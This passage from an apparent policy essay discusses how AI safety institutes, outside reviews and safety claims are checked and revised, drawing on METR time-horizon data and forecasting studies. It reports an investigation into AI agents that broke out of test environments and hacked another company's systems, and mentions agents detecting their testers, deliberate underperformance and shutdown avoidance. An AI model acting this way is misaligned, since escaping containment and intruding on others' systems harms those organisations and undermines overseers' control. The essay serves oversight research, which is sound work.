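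OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models were involved, what they did and why, and whether they had cooperated or hidden their actions. They did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had got into OpenAI's own systems, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, or whether the company's planned fixes were adequate. An outside reviewer of a safety failure would normally want to start with these omitted questions.

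The review also covered a narrow period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the reviewers to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR gives the formal period as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the records it read were from 7 July or later. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that OpenAI had noticed agents behaving unexpectedly and breaking out of their test environments as early as May.

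Within these limits, the investigators did well to question the data they received. At first OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and brought the total to about 1,300. They then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which each was written. This check convinced them that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

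The three investigators could not test the main model involved, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too. The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had itself taken a small part in the attack, to analyse most of it. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Axios reported that Ryan Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, semi-jokingly called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Having an unrelated company's model repeat part of the analysis would have been a useful check.

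METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information except the basic terms of the review. OpenAI allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than 100. METR said none of the unexplained removals was important to its conclusions. It also admitted that, while editing, it had thought about whether a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

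| Review | What the reviewers could examine | What the reviewed organisation controlled |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind safety case, April 2026 | Published documents | Very little once it had published them |
| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning, and unpublished information from four companies | Removal of its own information; silent withdrawal |
| OpenAI investigation, August 2026 | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages, and interviews with nine researchers | The questions, the dates, and removal of unpublished information |

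The reviewers with the least access had the most freedom. We would expect this, because a company that can refuse to be reviewed can ask for something in return for each document it shares. METR probably learned more by accepting the terms than by refusing them. But a reader who sees "independent" on all three reports should check what the reviewers had to agree to.

### Who reviews the institutes?

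Hardly anyone checks AI safety institutes' own systems in as much detail as the institutes check other people's. AISI's plan to have METR examine its July incident was good, but METR is not a complete outsider. According to its website, it is partnering with AISI and gives technical help to the EU AI Office. METR may still be a fair judge, and few other organisations have the skills. An outside statistician or safety engineer on the team would make such a review more convincing.

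Parliament can question AISI's ministers and officials, and a Commons committee has already established how much the institute relies on companies' goodwill. Committees are good at questions about powers and money. They are much less likely to discover that a test stopped an AI agent too early, because an MP would have to know what a fair test looks like and then read the records. The National Audit Office audits the department that AISI belongs to, but auditors mostly check whether the government accounted for its money properly and spent it well. An institute could pass that audit even if its risk model were mistaken. Congress and its auditors have the same difficulty with the American centre.

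The EU AI Office faces a tougher outside check, because companies can challenge its fines in the EU's courts. But the judges would mainly see cases where the Office had wrongly accused a company, since a company whose dangerous model was wrongly cleared has no reason to sue. If courts were the only outside reviewers, the Office would gradually learn to avoid false alarms but would learn nothing about the dangers it had missed.

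Professional auditors could provide more technical scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with secure access to confidential information check AI companies' safety claims. At the first of its four levels of assurance, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more confidential material and look at the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out any serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the third or fourth level.

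To limit conflicts of interest, the proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial ties, wait before moving to or from a job in the industry, and work on standard terms so that companies could not shop around for a lenient auditor. A separate body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, as the American accounting regulator does with accountancy firms. Some of the 48 authors work for organisations, such as METR, that already test AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. That is a good reason for someone else to write the auditors' rules, though not for rejecting the proposal.

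Brundage and colleagues wrote about companies, but much of this would apply to an institute too. Each year, an auditor could take one published finding, read the raw transcripts behind it, and check whether the institute's public conclusion follows from them. The auditor should check findings of "no serious risk" at least as often as warnings, since a company will usually challenge a warning unprompted.

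### Shared tools and shared mistakes

The institutes could also check one another. Members of their international network have worked on joint testing exercises, several use AISI's Inspect software, and the network has published guidance on best practice. Shared methods and tools make their results easier to compare. If two institutes test the same model with different software and report success rates of 30% and 50%, nobody can tell whether the difference comes from the model's behaviour or the software. Common tools also save small institutes a lot of work, and more users will find more of the bugs.

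But agreement between institutes that use the same tools is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose each institute has a 20% chance of missing a given danger. If two institutes' mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%.

Now suppose half of that 20% comes from a flaw in their shared software. There is a 10% chance that the software hides the danger from everyone. If it doesn't, each institute still has about an 11% chance of missing the danger by itself, which keeps the total at 20%. The chance that both miss it is then:

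0.10 + 0.90 × 0.11² ≈ 11%

Adding more institutes hardly helps if they all share the flawed software. With ten institutes testing the model, the chance that all of them miss the danger is still slightly above 10%, because the same flaw would affect all ten. If they were independent, the chance would be about one in ten million.

The institutes share more than software. If they all follow the same guidance on how long to run a test, and it sets the time too short, they will all stop too early. The people also overlap, because the field is young and the same experts advise governments, write auditing proposals and review safety cases. For example, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI contributed to both the auditing proposal and the review of DeepMind's safety case. This is not improper, but it means the two documents are not fully independent opinions.

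The errors a second institute can catch depend on how much of the work it repeats. Running the same test again will expose a typing error or an unlucky result. Building a new test for the same ability may expose a flaw in the original software. Neither will help if both institutes have chosen the wrong ability to test. To catch that mistake, the second institute has to start from the harm and work out how an AI system might cause it, without first reading the other institute's risk model.

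Institutes can do this and still run most tests with the same software, so that results stay comparable. They could set aside perhaps a fifth of their testing for methods that each team develops separately. The teams should exchange results only after each has written down its conclusions. When the conclusions differ, the common tests will help them find out why.

Outsiders could also test the institutes, as they test medical laboratories by sending them samples whose contents are already known. An independent group could train several harmless models, hide an unusual ability in some of them, and send the whole set to every institute. If eight out of ten institutes missed the same ability, they would know that their methods shared a blind spot. A good score would be less informative, because a planted ability may be easier to find than one that develops during training.

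### Conditions for a useful review

An institute should not choose its own reviewers or decide whether they get paid. A national science academy could select them and pay them with money the legislature has set aside in advance. Some reviewers should come from other fields, because people who have spent years running AI tests will tend to accept the same conventions. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case included specialists in system safety, which helps explain why they asked basic questions about what the system was and where the company would use it. The WHO's infection-control committee would have benefited from having a physicist for the same reason.

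Reviewers need the raw records and must be able to choose which ones to read. Suppose an institute has 1,000 transcripts, ten of which show a serious problem. A random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, while a random sample of 300 has about a 97% chance. If the institute picks the sample, reviewers may see none of the ten even if they read 300 transcripts. Reviewers should also be able to interview junior staff without a manager in the room.

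Outside reviewers must be free to publish an unwelcome conclusion. The institute can reasonably ask them to leave out details that would help an attacker, and some reviewers will need security clearance. But the published report should mark every removal and give a general reason for it. This applies even where the reviewers think the missing passage was unimportant, because they may be wrong, particularly if they hope to be invited back.

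Finally, the institute should have to reply publicly to each main finding, either by accepting it and describing what will change or by explaining why it disagrees. The glacier case shows that a reply alone is not enough. The IPCC's authors replied to their critics, but "Missed to clarify this one" was not an adequate answer. The reviewers should therefore publish a short verdict on the institute's replies, and someone outside the team that made the error should have the authority to send a bad reply back.

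These conditions are much easier to impose on a public institute than on a company. Barrett and colleagues worried that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases, and METR had a similar worry about investigations. An institute has less choice, because the government can make review a condition of its funding.

Cost is a real obstacle only for the smallest institutes. The IPCC review contract was worth $950,000 in 2010, which is a little over 1% of AISI's present annual budget but nearly 10% of the American centre's. The American centre could start with something like the DeepMind review, which took about four months of one person's time.

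## Rules that force a position to be revisited

The IPCC called in outside reviewers in 2010 because it had just been embarrassed in public. A body that reviews its positions only after a scandal will keep most of the mistakes that don't cause one. Rules can instead require it to reopen a position on a fixed date, or whenever specified evidence appears, even if nobody has complained. AI safety institutes need such rules more than medical bodies do, because their evidence goes out of date much faster.

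### How fast the evidence ages

METR measures AI progress with time horizons. It gives AI systems a set of tasks, mostly in software, and works out how long each takes a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the system works alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

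*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) over m months. The last column of the table uses METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025, a doubling every seven months.

| Period | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
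|---|---|---|
| One year | 10-fold | 3-fold |
| 21 months (the WHO's delay over the word "airborne") | 57-fold | 8-fold |
| Five years (one cycle of the American dietary guidelines) | 100,000-fold | 380-fold |

A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI at either speed. The table illustrates the mismatch, but it would make a bad forecast. Kinniment and colleagues put the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on METR's newest tasks. Multiplying that by 100,000 gives a task that would take one person more than 1,000 years of full-time work, and nobody could build such a test. Growth may slow long before then.

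Equal proportional increases in time horizon can also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the investor and writer Ramez Naam compared extrapolations from METR's data with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. The extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. If real work lagged by a constant factor of 33, the delay would be about five doublings, or 18 months, and annual reviews would be no more adequate. However, Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon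 grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. This matters more because the case for frequent review depends on the speed of growth.

The speed of METR's time horizon trend looks fairly solid, at least on METR's own tasks. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. It is much less clear how well the trend applies to work that needs judgement. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI tests for METR's own use, and that its staff judged none of the results good enough.

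### Living guidelines

Medicine addresses slow update cycles with living guidelines, which stay open to revision. Staff repeat the search for new studies every month or so and add any that qualify to the analysis. A standing panel reconsiders a recommendation when the new evidence meets a condition set in advance, for example that it could reverse the balance of benefit and harm. The panel revises each recommendation separately, so urgent advice about one drug does not have to wait for a new edition of the whole guideline.

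While the WHO was slow to update its position on airborne transmission, it was evidently able to change its advice publicly on COVID-19 drugs, for which it ran a living guideline. Results from its own large trial of the antiviral remdesivir came out in mid-October 2020, and about five weeks later it advised doctors not to use the drug in hospital patients. In April 2022, four months after another trial found that early treatment kept high-risk patients out of hospital, it recommended remdesivir for them.

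The comparison makes living guidelines look slightly better than they are, because the WHO's methods were designed for randomised drug trials. Frequent searches help only if they include the right kinds of evidence. A team that searched every month for randomised trials of airborne transmission would still have missed the evidence from outbreaks in choirs and quarantine hotels.

Living systematic reviews also take steady work. *Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* (Millard et al., 2019) followed six of them. The people working on them spent from five minutes to 32 hours a month on each, and had to check between three and 300 new papers. They were enthusiastic about the method, but had trouble with journals' publication processes and worried about long-term funding. A guideline also needs a panel's time.

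Checking often also creates false alarms. If a team tests a growing body of data for a treatment effect ten times, using the usual 5% standard each time, it has about a 19% chance of finding an effect at least once when there is none. Teams can use a stricter standard for each test, but they will then respond more slowly to real effects.

Most medical guidelines age slowly, so checking them every three years is enough. An AI institute could reserve the living method for its few most important judgements. Its staff would look for new papers, new models, accidents, other institutes' results and better ways of getting performance out of old models. If AISI had listed "an agent works out who is testing it" as a trigger for reviewing test security, its April 2026 finding would have led it to reconsider internet access three months before agents misused that access.

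### A safety claim with an expiry date

A living guideline works only while somebody keeps reviewing new evidence. An expiry date protects against neglect, because the institute must stop relying on a claim after that date unless it renews the claim. Similarly, DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was meant to cover the model's immediate successors for only about four months. An institute can also state conditions of invalidity, events that would end the claim before its expiry date.

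Suppose the institute claims that "No AI system available to the public can shut down a hospital's network without human help." It thinks the attack would take a skilled person 400 hours, and that the best public system has a 50% time horizon of 25 hours. The horizon would have to double four times to reach 400 hours, which would take a little over 14 months at METR's rate, so an expiry date one year away looks safe.

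But criminals do not need to succeed half the time. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here h is the 50% horizon and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the horizon at a 10% success rate is 25 × 9 = 225 hours. The attack is then only 1.8 times longer than the horizon, a gap the trend would close in about three months. METR also says its choice of tasks often leaves horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If the true 50% horizon is 50 hours, a gang that accepts one success in ten attempts can already carry out the attack.

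The institute should therefore weaken the claim to "we have not seen a public system do this in our tests" and let it expire after three months. It could add that the claim ends at once if:

- a public system completes the whole attack in a simulated hospital network, even once
- better tools or more computing time double an existing system's score
- investigators trace a real attack of this kind to an AI agent working alone
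- testers discover that a system had deliberately underperformed.

If one of these things happens, the institute should publicly withdraw the claim that day, even if it has no replacement yet. American paediatricians withdrew their peanut advice in 2008 before they had new advice to replace it. The institute should mark the claim "not currently assessed", because a claim's expiry is not evidence that hospitals are in danger.

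Renewal can become a formality. American officials have to revisit their dietary advice every five years, but they kept the limit on total fat after a large trial had failed to support it. California's annual review of its computing threshold can only recommend a change. Renewal should at least require a new test with the strongest tools available at the time. This requirement limits how many claims an institute can renew. Renewing 50 claims every three months, at five working days each, would take 1,000 working days a year, or between four and five full-time employees. Claims that no urgent decision depends on can have expiry dates of a year or more.

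### Keeping score

Expiry dates make people look again, but they don't reveal whose judgement has been good. Scored forecasts can. The usual measure is the Brier score, which for a single yes-or-no question is:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The final score is the average over many questions. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

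| Forecast for the next six months | Analyst A | Analyst B | Happened? | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model passes the institute's hacking test | 10% | 60% | Yes | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| A public model beats its hardest simulated network | 20% | 70% | Yes | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| An AI agent working alone shuts down a hospital | 5% | 40% | No | 0.0025 | 0.16 |
| Average | | | | 0.48 | 0.14 |

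Analyst A did worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone by, but the same difference over fifty questions would be hard to dismiss.

The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying 30%. Saying 0% to sound reassuring raises the expected score to 0.30, and saying 50% to sound alarmed raises it to 0.25.

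The best evidence on how people forecast AI comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war or "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions on general topics. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known.

Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what actually happened on three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Scored as answers to a yes-or-no question,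 those forecasts get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84. General progress in AI would raise all four results, so they are not independent, and the forecasts are closer to one big mistake than to four.

They could also be too optimistic about technology. They expected machines to be capturing 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air by 2024 as they really were. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not clearly beat the trend. An institute should therefore start with the trend and ask anyone who departs from it to explain why.

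The participants who were most and least accurate on short-term questions had similar views on the risk of human extinction. The Brier score also cannot directly settle disagreements about that risk. If a disaster does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.01% scores 0.00000001. Both scores are practically perfect, even though the first forecaster thought the disaster was 100 times as likely.

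### Finding a question that both sides care about

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried to get the two sides to change each other's minds through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to choose evidence that both would accept. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg and Karger, 2025) describes the results.

The study had 22 participants, 11 concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptical. The concerned group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read each other's arguments, discussed them, and proposed questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For each question they estimated how much either answer would change their view of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad) by 2100.

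The concerned group's median estimate fell only from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lack of time or effort is a poor explanation for such small changes, since eight weeks is far longer than most experts ever spend on their opponents' arguments. The two groups expected fairly similar things by 2030, and disagreed mainly about what would happen after that and about how readily to believe in unprecedented dangers.

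The sceptics and the concerned group did find some common ground. One of the questions that mattered most to both was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude before 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR's May 2026 report on agents inside AI companies seems to fall short of that conclusion, since METR found that the agents could not have made a rogue deployment hard to shut down. The two groups' forecasts were also closer over a longer period. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%.

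The researchers expected that answering even the best question the two sides shared would close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of twenty. That figure is rough because it comes from 22 people. An institute with limited staff could still use the method to choose its tests, since a result that would move both sides a little is more useful than one that only people who already agree with it will accept.

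An AI safety institute could also record which results would change its staff's estimates, and by how much. If a sceptic on the staff says in January that a certain result would raise their estimate from 1% to 5%, colleagues can ask about that prediction when the result arrives in June. Most people find it much easier to explain away a surprising finding than their own prediction of how they would react to it.

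### How METR replaced its own tasks

An institute that revises its conclusions must sometimes revise its tests as well. METR has been unusually open about doing so. Its first set of 170 tasks had too few long ones to measure the newest models, and some tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass by cheating. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This raised the total to 228 and the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31.

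METR also moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's software. To separate the effect of the new software from that of the new tasks, it first ran five models on the old tasks with both the old and the new software. Two models did significantly better with the old software, but METR concluded that the switch explained relatively little of the change in its estimates.

The new tasks had a larger effect. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because older models now looked weaker and newer ones stronger, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, equivalent to growth of 6.9-fold a year instead of 4.6-fold. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration came from the change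 of tasks.

In early March METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. In May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. It lists these corrections with their dates on the page where it publishes its estimates, which is much better practice than editing the page silently. It also publishes its data and code there, and outsiders have been able to redo the analysis and dispute it.

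METR still has not solved the problem of measuring very long tasks. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January set and relied on estimates for the rest. Human times in the November set are also mostly estimates, according to Faisal. Paying people to spend a week on each of dozens of tasks is expensive, and by the time they finish, the models may have improved.

### When revision goes wrong

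Frequent changes to a test make it hard to compare results over time. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, METR had measured a new model at roughly 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought the prediction was much too low. METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the prediction, but METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, so nobody can score the prediction fairly. Forecasters should specify which version of a test they mean, and the institute should keep that version running until the forecast is due.

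Keeping a core of unchanged tasks in every new version would also help. METR left about 100 of its original 170 tasks unchanged in the January revision. If a model does better on the new version but no better on the core, the test has probably become easier. Institutes need to keep the core secret and replace it gradually as models master it. They should publish results on both versions for at least one round.

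Outside pressure is a worse danger. If a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 180 minutes, GPT-5 would have been exempt on METR's old tasks and covered on the new ones. There is no sign that METR chose its tasks to produce such a result, but an institute that could choose the version after seeing the scores could decide whether a model like GPT-5 was covered. A minister or a company with a product to release would have a strong incentive to tell the institute that the stricter version needed more work.

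Companies have already written some flexibility into their own rules. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to check first that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to acknowledge any change publicly. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met them. If every developer had the same clause, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

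An institute can protect itself by setting the test, the threshold and the method of analysis before it sees a model's results. Any later change would apply only to the next model, unless it corrects an outright error, in which case staff should publish the result with and without the correction. Staff could also be allowed to tighten a threshold immediately as a precaution, but need a published reason and an outside reviewer's agreement to loosen one.

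A body that can add precautions in a day but needs a year to remove them will gradually collect bad ones. The FDA's boxed warning on hormones was also a precaution, and it stayed on vaginal creams for 22 years without good evidence. An emergency precaution should therefore have an expiry date like any other claim, perhaps six months away, and the people who want to keep it should have to justify it.
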